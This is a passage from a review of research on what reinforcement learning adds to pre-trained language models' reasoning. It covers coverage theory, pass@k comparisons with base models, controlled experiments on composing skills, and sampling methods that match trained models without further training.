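Partial rewards, which credit each correct step, bring the same saving in their model. If a checker could confirm every step and let the model continue from the last correct one, the ten-step solution would take about 33 single-step attempts, an average of 3.3 per step. Such a checker is hard to build. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) notes that as training changes the language model, a learned reward model has to judge text less and less like its own training data. Small changes of wording can also shift its scores a lot.

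Demonstrations raise the success rate before reinforcement learning begins. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* using parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. Keeping a running tally is easy to learn from examples, but researchers believe that learning to give the answer in a single step takes exponentially many. In one setting, a quarter of the training sequences included the tally and the rest had only the bits and the answer. After small transformers had trained from scratch on about 13 million sequences of 50 bits, their most likely response was still no more accurate than chance. They had learned the tally but used it only a quarter of the time, as often as it appeared in the data. Reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to 100% within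 a small number of updates.

Reinforcement learning is fast here because a response with the tally is always right, while a guess is right half the time. If each round of training keeps only the correct responses, the odds of using the tally double every round. The tally becomes the most likely response once more than a third of responses use it. This takes one round if 25% of responses use the tally at the start, and nine if one in a thousand do. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this for a simpler linear model, where the procedure stays efficient unless the demonstrations are exponentially rare in the number of bits. The model learned the tally in the first stage of training, and reinforcement learning made it use the tally.

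In a similar case from Qu's composed-skill experiments, three models trained on 100 worked examples produced no successes for reinforcement learning to reward. With 300 examples, they succeeded on 0.1% to 0.5% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 17% and 40%.

### The coverage principle

The cost of search depends on how much probability the base model gives to good answers, which researchers call its coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it exactly. Let π be the distribution that the training data come from and π̂ the pre-trained model. The coverage profile is

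Cov_N(π‖π̂) = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ],

where x is a random question and y a random answer to it from the data. It is the share of answers that are at least N times less likely under the model than in the data. Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means that the model seldom neglects an answer so badly that N attempts would probably miss it. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. In best-of-N sampling, the model makes N attempts and a checker keeps the best.

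Developers usually judge pre-training by its loss, the average penalty for giving low probability to the actual text. Two models with the same loss can differ in how many questions they answer correctly after repeated attempts. Suppose each question has exactly one answer in the data. Model A gives every answer a probability of 1/8, while model B gives 90% of the answers a probability of 1 and the other 10% a probability of 2^−30, about one in a billion. Model A's loss is 3 bits on every question. Model B's loss is 0 on most questions and 30 bits on the rest, which also averages 3. With 100 attempts per question, model A will almost certainly find every answer, but model B will almost certainly miss a tenth of them even with a million attempts per question.

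Small errors on each token also add up to a large total loss over a long solution. In a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that coverage could get worse while the model's overall fit to the data kept improving. The saved version of the model with the best fit did not perform best when given many attempts.

Even so, their main theorem shows that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage. The loss is logarithmic, so underestimating the probability of a training example by a factor of N adds about log N to the loss. A model that does this for many examples therefore cannot be the one that fits the data best. The bound does not depend directly on answer length, and it tightens as the amount of data grows.

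The theorem assumes that the data contain good answers to the task at a reasonable rate, that some model of the chosen type could match the data exactly, and that questions come from the same distribution in both stages. It also assumes that the training text consists of question-and-answer pairs, unlike web text. If the result carries over to real pre-training, putting good answers into the data should do more for later reinforcement learning than lowering the average loss on everything else, and a developer choosing which saved version to train further should compare coverage instead of loss. Developers can't compute coverage directly because the true probabilities behind the data are unknown, so Chen and colleagues suggest a tournament. For each pair of candidate models, the developer counts how many examples one makes at least N times less likely than the other, then picks the candidate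 whose highest count against any other is lowest.

### Whether a better algorithm could avoid the cost

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count two costs separately: how many answers an algorithm samples from the model, and how many of them it sends for scoring. Their measure of coverage is the largest factor by which the ideal policy π* raises the probability of any answer:

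C_cov = max π*(y|x) / π0(y|x).

This is roughly the number of samples from the base model that it takes for a high reward to turn up by chance.

They find that poor coverage need not increase the number of answers that must be scored, because an algorithm that seeks out informative answers can learn from few scores. Poor coverage does increase the number of samples needed. In the worst case, any algorithm in their framework needs on the order of C_cov samples, unless it scores a large share of all possible answers. Their proof uses a case where only one answer earns the reward and the algorithm doesn't know which. The algorithm can either search through the possible parameter settings, which takes exponentially long when there are many parameters, or sample from the base model until that answer appears.

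Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many samples but requests scores only for answers that differ enough from those already scored. This suits tasks where checking is expensive, such as those that need human judges. They also show that exploring step by step requires coverage of single tokens rather than whole answers, if a token-by-token model can represent the ideal policy. The same effect explains the drop from 170,000 attempts to 33 in the ten-step example.

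These theorems cover models with fixed internal features, where training adjusts only how the model combines them. Training a whole transformer changes the features too, and practice on easier problems may make a hard one easier to learn. Theory therefore gives good reason to think that the base model determines how hard it is for reinforcement learning to teach an ability, but we cannot use it to determine whether a model could have learned a given ability this way. Chen and colleagues say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed are unknown.

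Sampling the base model before reinforcement learning gives only limited information about whether training can succeed. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row on a question, the success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3.7 in 10,000. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, a training run that makes a million attempts at the question will produce about 100 successes. If it is one in a trillion, the run will almost certainly produce none, unless practice on other problems raises the rate along the way. A tester who stopped at 8,192 attempts would have a 44% chance of seeing only failures at the higher rate, and would almost certainly see only failures at the lower one.

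## Controlled experiments where the pre-training is known

In theory, what reinforcement learning can add depends on how often the base model already produces something worth rewarding. With a commercial model, it is very hard to explain why the base model does or doesn't, because developers rarely publish the pre-training text. Many experiments use Alibaba's Qwen models, and Alibaba has not disclosed the synthetic maths and code in their pre-training data. If a Qwen model solves a new kind of problem after reinforcement learning, it may have learned the skill during that training, or it may have already learned it from the undisclosed data.

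Several groups have therefore run less realistic experiments that they can control more closely. Some train a small model from scratch on data they chose themselves. Others take an ordinary model and invent a task that cannot have been in its training text. They can then compare copies of a model that differ in only one respect.

### Facts and skills under supervised fine-tuning

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied what supervised fine-tuning does to a skill the model already has. They built some of their small transformers with Tracr, a tool that translates a program directly into a transformer's parameters. They pre-trained others on strings from an invented grammar, with five families of counting and indexing tasks.

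Suppose the original model counts the letter a, and the fine-tuning task is to count the letter b. If every fine-tuning string has three more b's than a's, the model can answer correctly by counting a's and adding three. It would then wrongly answer five for a string with two a's and nine b's. Jain and colleagues planted regularities like this one and found that fine-tuning usually left the old skill in place and added a small transformation, which they call a wrapper. When they removed a few weights or neurons, the model went back to its old task. Fine-tuning it again on some of the original data also brought the old skill back within a few update steps. They found the same pattern in a model trained on simple children's stories.

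This is good evidence that a skill can survive inside a model whose behavior shows no sign of it, which matters for any attempt to train a dangerous ability away. It is weaker evidence about whether fine-tuning can create skills. Jain and colleagues chose to study models that already had something relevant to the new task, and they fine-tuned with small updates, often at a tenth to a thousandth of the pre-training learning rate. Both choices make a superficial change likely. They also define capability broadly, counting a skill as present if a simple linear layer could read the right answer from the model's internal state at some depth, even if no prompt would get the model to write it.

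The way facts are presented in pre-training can determine whether a model can learn to use them in fine-tuning. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li pre-trained models on biographies of invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about some of those people, and tested them on the others. When each biography had appeared in only one wording, the models memorized the text but failed nearly every question about the people in the test group, regardless of the fine-tuning. When pre-training included the same biography in several wordings or with its sentences shuffled, the models could answer. The likely reason is that a model that has only seen a birthplace directly after a birth date learns to write the place after the date without connecting it to the person's name.

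In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer factual questions from memory and varied the share of examples whose answers it did not already know. The model was full-size and its pre-training set was unknown, so they had to judge what it knew from its answers. The model learned the new facts significantly more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it gave more false answers to other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts it had learned. They concluded that models get most of their factual knowledge from pre-training and that fine-tuning teaches them to use it more efficiently.

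*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews explanations from later studies. One is imitation. If fine-tuning pairs questions the model cannot answer with confident answers, the model learns to respond confidently to any question it cannot answer. Another is spillover, in which learning a new fact makes the words of its answer more likely in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that learns that a minor actor was born in Leeds may start saying that other people were born there. A developer can add facts late in training, as Raghavendra and colleagues did with their hundred news events, but adding them in bulk makes the model less accurate elsewhere.

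### Two measurements to make before reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning experiments seem to contradict one another. Qu argues that they mostly involve models in different starting states, and proposes two measurements to tell those states apart.

Full-solution support is how often the base model solves the whole problem, within a number of attempts that a training run could afford. In practice it is pass@k at the largest k the tester can pay for, so it is a rough, measurable relative of coverage. Atomic primitive coverage is whether the model can carry out each step when someone supplies the correct intermediate result and names the operation to perform. If q_j is the chance of getting step j right under those conditions, the score for problem x is that of its weakest step:

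c(x) = min_j q_j.

If a solution needs four steps, and a model gets three of them right 95% of the time but the fourth only 10% of the time, it will solve at most 10% of problems. Qu also suggests giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes. If it nearly always finishes from step two but never from the start, the difficulty is in planning or in getting started.

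Together the measurements give three regimes.

| Regime | Separate steps | Whole solutions | Expected effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Reliable | Turn up in sampling | Large gains at k = 1, small gains at large k |
| Composition-limited | Reliable | Very rare or never seen | Gains at every k if training finds some complete solutions, otherwise none |
| Acquisition-limited | At least one missing or unreliable | Very rare or never seen | Little or nothing until other training supplies the missing step |

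A model might also solve whole problems while failing the separate steps. Qu treats this as a sign that the test is flawed, since the model may be using another method or have memorized the answers. The boundaries between regimes are also not sharp. A solution that appears once in five attempts and one that appears once in 100,000 can both belong to the amplification regime, although the second takes far more compute to train on.

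Qu's experiments with five-digit strings cover all three regimes. Some copies of each model learned only the rotation, and others learned the addition as well. Some then saw 100 or 300 worked examples that chained the two. The table gives the single-attempt success rate on new chained problems, before and after identical reinforcement learning.

| Supervised training beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
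|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 300 chained examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| Both operations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, then 100 chained examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Both operations, then 300 chained examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Of the models that knew both operations, only Gemma, which had a few early successes, improved without chained examples. Knowing both operations still reduced the number of chained examples needed. A hundred gave every model that knew both some success, while the models that knew only rotation needed 300.

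The bottom row shows amplification. Qwen3-1.7B gained 24 points at one attempt but only 11 points at 64 attempts, from a starting point of 89%.

The evidence for the second measurement, which tests steps separately, is weaker. Models trained on the addition step only inside chained examples scored between 0 and 1% when tested on it alone, yet used it correctly in some of their complete solutions. At least in that setting, the separate test missed a skill the models had. Qu acknowledges not having shown that this measurement predicts anything beyond what full-solution support predicts. In these results, the best predictor of a gain was whether any complete solution appeared during training.

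### Amplifying habits from pre-training

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case of amplification in *Echo Chamber*. They pre-trained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical documents mixed with large collections of solved word problems. Each collection had its own format, so the format of an answer showed which data the model was drawing on. TinyGSM has 12.3 million solutions written as short programs, OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million in a different style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million in ordinary prose. They then ran reinforcement learning on grade-school maths problems, with a reward for each correct final answer.

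A 150-million-parameter model pre-trained on all three collections was writing almost all its answers in the TinyGSM format within its first pass over those problems. Its accuracy rose most at the same time. The majority answer from 64 attempts also became about 5 points more accurate, but pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. The model had become more reliable but less varied. A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model preserved some of the other formats, and pass@64 then held steady with about the same single-attempt accuracy.

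Reinforcement learning did not always favor the most accurate answer format. One model, whose pre-training data included OpenMathInstruct1 four times, at first wrote 62% of its answers in that dataset's style and 28% in TinyGSM's. Reinforcement learning shifted it to TinyGSM's style. Another model, whose data included OpenMathInstruct1 eight times, started with a similar split but settled on OpenMathInstruct1's style, even though its TinyGSM-style answers had been more accurate at the start. It ended up less accurate than the first model. So a developer who rewards only correct answers can still reinforce a less accurate format learned in pre-training.

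Reinforcement learning also improved a model pre-trained on TinyGSM alone, so its effect was not limited to choosing a format. This model's programs became more uniform in small details such as the type of quotation mark. Reinforcement learning on grade-school problems raised scores on harder competition problems that were not in its training set. Repeating TinyGSM up to eight times in pre-training gave the highest final score and the largest gain from reinforcement learning, which suggests that models this small could still become much more reliable at a format they had seen often.

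### Problems just beyond the pre-training range

*Echo Chamber* shows which habits reinforcement learning strengthens, but its problems were much like those in pre-training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled difficulty as well. They generated word problems from diagrams showing which quantities depend on which, which let them set the exact number of arithmetic operations and put the same calculation into a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival. For example, "The zoo has four lions and twice as many elephants. How many animals is that?" takes two operations. A program checked every intermediate step as well as the final answer, so a lucky guess could not count as a success even with 128 attempts.

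They pre-trained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations. With 128 attempts per problem, it could solve nearly all problems of that length, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They then ran reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems, training each copy of the model on a different range of difficulty.

On problems of up to ten operations, training made single attempts more accurate but never improved pass@128, which was expected because pass@128 was already close to 100%. On longer problems, the copy trained on 11 to 14 operations improved its pass@128 by as much as 42 points, with gains both within that range and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which it had never trained on. Rewards leveled off early for copies trained on easy or very hard problems.

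Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that reinforcement learning improves pass@128 only if pre-training has not already covered the task heavily and the training problems are at the edge of the model's ability, where it fails most attempts but not all. They think this explains why studies of ordinary maths benchmarks, such as Yue and colleagues' tests on real models, find that base models given enough attempts catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning, while studies of unfamiliar puzzles find real gains.

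Their own estimate of the computing used makes the gains less surprising. They estimate that each reinforcement learning problem takes as much computing as predicting about 20,000 tokens of text, since the model writes six attempts of up to 2,048 tokens, and scoring and learning from each attempt takes more computing. At that rate, 200,000 problems are equivalent to roughly 4 billion tokens, or 40% of the pre-training run. This is an upper estimate because it assumes full-length answers, but it is still a lot of practice for a small model on one kind of problem.

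Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of harder problems, those with seven to ten operations, in the pre-training data. A larger share always gave a better final model, but the gain from reinforcement learning peaked at a share of about 20%, where pass@128 on the longest problems rose by more than 22 points. At 50%, reinforcement learning added less. A small gain from reinforcement learning can therefore mean that the model had already learned most of the skill in pre-training.

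### Learning to combine skills

Yuan, Chen et al. (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it learned separately. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names. For instance, func_16 removes repeated neighboring letters, and func_15 puts quotation marks around every letter. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b», while the opposite order gives «a»«a»«b», so the model has to apply nested functions from the inside out.

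The researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all 25 functions one at a time. Given the definitions, the model wrote worked solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the correct ones with the definitions removed, so that it had to recall what each name meant. They then split the functions into two groups, trained the model on combinations from one group, and tested it on combinations from the other.

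Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%. If errors were independent, that would give about 81% on combinations of two, but the model stayed below 25%, and it got almost nothing right on combinations of three or more. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two raised accuracy on combinations of three from about 5% to about 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%. The model also became much less likely to ignore the nesting or misread the order, and 55% of its remaining errors were wrong predictions for a single function.

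Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, in which they trained the model on its own correct solutions to the same problems as ordinary examples. This improved accuracy on combinations of three by less than one point. They then taught a model the basic skills of Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, but never showed it how to combine those skills. After practice on combined string functions, it solved 35% of the game's three-level problems.

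Whether this counts as a new skill again depends on the definition. Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a way of combining old ones that lets the model solve problems it previously could not. The higher-level problems fit this definition, because the base model's pass@k on them was near zero even with many attempts. But the base model already solved 5% of three-function problems in one attempt, so it must have solved two-function problems fairly often, which gave the algorithm many correct answers to reward.

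Other teams had less success. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of small algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if supervised fine-tuning had included some chains of two. Without those examples it produced no improvement, although the models could solve each part. The researchers note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar failure on chains of four string functions, where reinforcement learning alone never passed 3% accuracy. Supervised training on combined problems first raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. With a simpler set of functions, the figures were 48% and 61%.

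Qu's distinction probably explains much of the disagreement. Llama 3.1 8B had been trained on a great deal of computer code, which is full of functions inside functions, so it sometimes solved two-function problems without being taught how. Where complete solutions were too rare to find, a few examples of combination supplied them. Either way, a developer building an agent that searches a database and then updates a calendar should train it on the whole sequence. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills was often not enough for combined tasks.

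### From no successes in 128 attempts to nearly all

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the most dramatic result of this kind in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so neither could have appeared in any model's pre-training. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept any robot whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

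Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures are consistent with an average success rate of up to about 0.02%. Training that rewarded only fully correct programs did not improve the model. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. Partial scores rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. Partial credit may have stopped helping because a program that rejects every input passes every test case where rejection is the right answer.

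But the model was by then a better starting point. When the team switched back to rewarding only perfect programs, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, or 350,000 attempts, and then rose abruptly to almost 100%. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 400 would have concluded that reinforcement learning could not teach this skill.

Practicing on easier puzzles could also help the model learn the target puzzles, but only if the two were similar. After some basic puzzles, one copy of the model practiced recognizing repeated color patterns and went on to master HAS. Another copy practiced puzzles of about the same difficulty, which involved reading the colors as binary digits and comparing the result with a number, and it never got far with HAS. On a harder family called PREPEND, even giving partial credit failed, and the rate of perfect programs stayed at zero throughout.

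This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can get a model to solve problems it previously failed at pass@128, but weaker evidence that the model learned everything from scratch. Sun and colleagues describe the puzzles as unlike conventional programming, but they also compare the game to building finite-state automata, and detecting a pattern in a string is a standard textbook exercise in that subject. The model had probably seen the idea many times, but it lacked a way to carry it out with the two kinds of part the game allows.

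### When an ingredient is missing

To test what happens when pre-training leaves something out, Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models on zoo problems of every length and varying amounts of two-operation school problems. Every model then went through the same reinforcement learning on an equal mix of zoo and school problems with up to 20 operations.

When school problems made up none or 0.1% of the pre-training data, reinforcement learning failed to teach the model to solve them. At 1% it worked, even on school problems of 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points. The model had learned long calculations from zoo problems and needed only a little exposure to school vocabulary to apply them to school problems. On longer problems it also produced some reasoning structures that differed from those in the zoo solutions it had seen.

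The 1% figure is a share of 10 billion tokens, or around 100 million tokens about one narrow topic. In a real pre-training run of 10 trillion tokens, 1% would be 100 billion tokens, as much as the whole mid-training mix of Olmo 3. The study does not establish whether the share or the absolute amount matters, so the figure may not apply to larger runs. The threshold also depended on the kind of data. When school problems made up 0.1% of the pre-training data but included all lengths up to 20 operations, reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone improved the model on school problems.

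Mid-training can fill such gaps deliberately. Zhang and colleagues split a fixed computing budget between further text prediction on problems of 11 to 14 operations and reinforcement learning on the same mix. For single attempts, giving 20% of the budget to reinforcement learning worked best on problems in that range, while 80% was better on the longest problems. On the longest problems, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points in the main comparison. But once the budget reached the equivalent of 8.4 billion tokens, using all of it for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@128 on those problems. In this setting, mid-training mostly reduced the computing needed, since reinforcement learning alone could find the solutions with a large enough budget.

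### Small models and artificial tasks

These models range from 100 million parameters to about 8 billion, and size can change the outcome. In *Echo Chamber*, the 150-million-parameter model settled on short programs, while a 1-billion-parameter model with the same pre-training settled on prose and became more accurate. Someone who studied only the smaller model would have predicted the wrong format for the larger one.

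The tasks are also unusually well defined. Each string problem has one correct sequence of operations, and Zhang and colleagues could check every step because their own program generated the problems. A proof or a piece of software can usually be broken down in several ways, and people may disagree about what its parts are. Qu names this ambiguity as the main obstacle to applying the two measurements to ordinary reasoning.

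Some of these studies also control pre-training only partially. Yuan and colleagues and Sun and colleagues began with released models, so they know that the function names and the puzzle language were new to the models, but not which related skills the models already had. Only researchers who trained models from scratch can tell what their models lacked, and those models learned almost nothing except the task.

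Most of these experiments also use "skill" in a narrow sense, to mean a longer or new combination of things the model can already do separately. Sun and colleagues tested a broader kind of skill with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning on simple scenes, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 70–85% of new scenes of the same kind but under 10% of the hardest ones. On scenes that combined two features it had practiced separately, such as a moving box and gravity, its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70%. On scenes that called for a different kind of insight, such as finding starting positions that make a ball retrace its path forever, it stayed close to zero. But this was one short run on a small model, and on HAS the same kind of model had also seemed unable to learn for several hundred steps.

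## Tests on real reasoning models

Experiments with small models and invented tasks can show what reinforcement learning can do, but not what it did to the reasoning models that laboratories have released. To find out, researchers give the same problems to a released model and the model it was trained from, and let each try many times. Researchers have disputed the results since 2025.

### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

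*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions that other teams had already trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The maths models were built on Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and were tested on six benchmarks ranging from grade-school problems to the AIME. The code models had 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the model for problems with diagrams, which accepts images, had 7 billion. The maths models had gone straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The code and diagram models had started from models that already followed instructions or reasoned at length, so for them "base" means the model just before reinforcement learning.

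With one attempt per problem, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the base models, the strongest of them by nearly 30%. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The same reversal occurred on code and image problems. When the researchers trained a model themselves, its single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. They also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on new problems of the same kind. With all six, single-attempt accuracy stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so the training had used only part of what the base model could already do.

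The base model could solve nearly all the 2024 AIME problems that the trained model could solve. Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to each token of the trained model's answers, and found those answers about as probable as its own most likely answers. This check covers only two problems, with 16 answers to each, so it adds little evidence.

Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation improved results at every number of attempts when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was fine-tuned on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns from a stronger model, while current reinforcement learning stays within the limits of the base model. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) likewise reports that reinforcement learning raised accuracy at one attempt but not pass@k at large k in Qwen2.5 models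 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

The contrast with distillation shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn skills that its own reinforcement learning did not produce. It doesn't settle where those skills come from, because DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned to reason by reinforcement learning, starting from a much larger base model. The question remains how DeepSeek-R1 got the patterns it passed on.

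### What a high pass@k is worth

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On grade-school maths, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, and on the image problems 7 of 8 for both models.

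That is reassuring for grade-school maths, but it rests on very few problems for the AIME, where guessing matters most. Luck also helps the base model more, because its attempts vary more and so cover more different numbers over hundreds of tries. The results on code answer this worry better, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident, and the base models overtook the trained ones there too.

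Pass@k assumes that someone can tell which attempt is right, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the model. On the train problem, the base model's 64 attempts contain about three right answers, and a user without an answer key has to choose among them. Choosing the most common answer fails if any one wrong answer is more common than the right one. The user also pays for 64 attempts. A programmer with good tests can get close to pass@64 in practice, but someone asking for medical advice gets something closer to pass@1. Yue and colleagues accept this and say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical value.

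Every attempt also has a length limit, and an attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, used this to take apart the gains of 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All 20 had started from "thinking" models, which already write out long reasoning before they answer. Yang divides each gain at one attempt into three parts:

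- finishing, which is giving an answer before the limit;
- reliability, which is being right more often once finished;
- reach, which is solving problems where the starting model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong, minus the reverse.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. Yang selected problems on which a trained model had finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens. The trained models scored 68% on these problems and the starting models 44%, but the starting models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens. Where the starting model already had enough tokens to finish, the gain came mostly from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of maths and physics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, by sampling again or reading the working, and the result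 held for only 3.5% of them.

Allowing only eight attempts makes the result stronger, because a starting model can easily miss a problem it could have solved when it has so few tries. The main weakness is the choice of tasks. All 20 models had trained on competition maths, and nearly all had seen little or no physics in reinforcement learning, so Yang's tests cover subjects that pre-training had covered heavily or that the later training barely touched.

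### Getting the gain without the training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a base model's better answers more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should do about as well. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, without training or an answer checker. They raised the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescaled, so that an answer twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely.

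Low temperature, a common setting, does something similar to each token separately, but it can favor different answers. Suppose one answer starting with "Let" has a probability of 0.4, and three answers starting with "First" have 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers favors the "Let" answer over the other three together, by 0.16 to 0.12. Squaring the probabilities of the opening words favors "First", by 0.36 to 0.16. Working with whole answers avoids favoring an opening that is likely overall but doesn't lead to any especially likely answer.

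Karan and Du use an approximation because nobody can list every possible answer. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The procedure then picks a random earlier point, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps either the old or the new version, depending on how probable each is under the base model. It repeats this ten times before starting the next block. The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt. The reinforcement learning used only MATH problems.

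| Model and benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, maths | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, code | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, code | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

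For the two Qwen models, power sampling recovered about 86% of reinforcement learning's gain in maths, and changing the temperature alone recovered between half and two thirds. Power sampling beat reinforcement learning on Phi, but this isn't evidence about what successful training does, because reinforcement learning barely improved that model's maths and made its coding worse.

Power sampling also kept its answers varied, so it stayed ahead of the trained model when both had several attempts. It uses about nine times as many tokens per answer, which would be expensive for a company with millions of users. It can help only where the base model's more probable answers tend to be right. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) points out that if most of the gain from training is sharpening of this kind, better sampling could replace much of the training, and progress would level off at a limit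 set by the pre-trained model.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied the internal activity of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during reinforcement learning on maths. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates a model's activity into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can make sense of many of them. The researchers trained a single autoencoder on activity from 13 points in the reinforcement learning, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout.

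Most of the change was in about ten features near the end of the network. Those that grew stronger were active on text such as arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. Du and colleagues added those features to the original model without training it. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the model after reinforcement learning. When they ignored the format, accuracy changed much less. So a large part of the early gain came from putting answers where the grading program could find them.

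Longer training had a larger effect, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 further steps. All the rates that Du and colleagues give for this model are multiples of 1/120, which suggests the test had 120 problems. If so, the model went from 36 correct answers to 49, and some of that gain could be due to chance.

For another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they collected 29 grade-school problems that the base model got wrong when it always took the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This kind of evidence has become popular, but these problems were not hard for the base model, which solved them 23.5% of the time in a single attempt. The result shows that reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on those problems, but it is not evidence about problems that the base model solves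 once in 10,000 attempts.

### Longer training and earlier training

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues came from Nvidia. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, on many kinds of task, including logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model solved some tasks every time, although the base model never answered them correctly, however many samples they drew. They attributed this to the length of the training and the novelty of the tasks.

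Yang's 20 models include a later version, ProRL v2. On physics, at the length limit used in its training, its whole gain came from finishing more of its answers. Yang tested only maths and physics, and ProRL's most striking gains were on unfamiliar tasks, so this doesn't refute the original claim. Together, the results suggest that long training adds most where pre-training covered least, which is also the pattern in the controlled experiments. The model that ProRL started from had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it had many reasoning habits to apply to a new puzzle.

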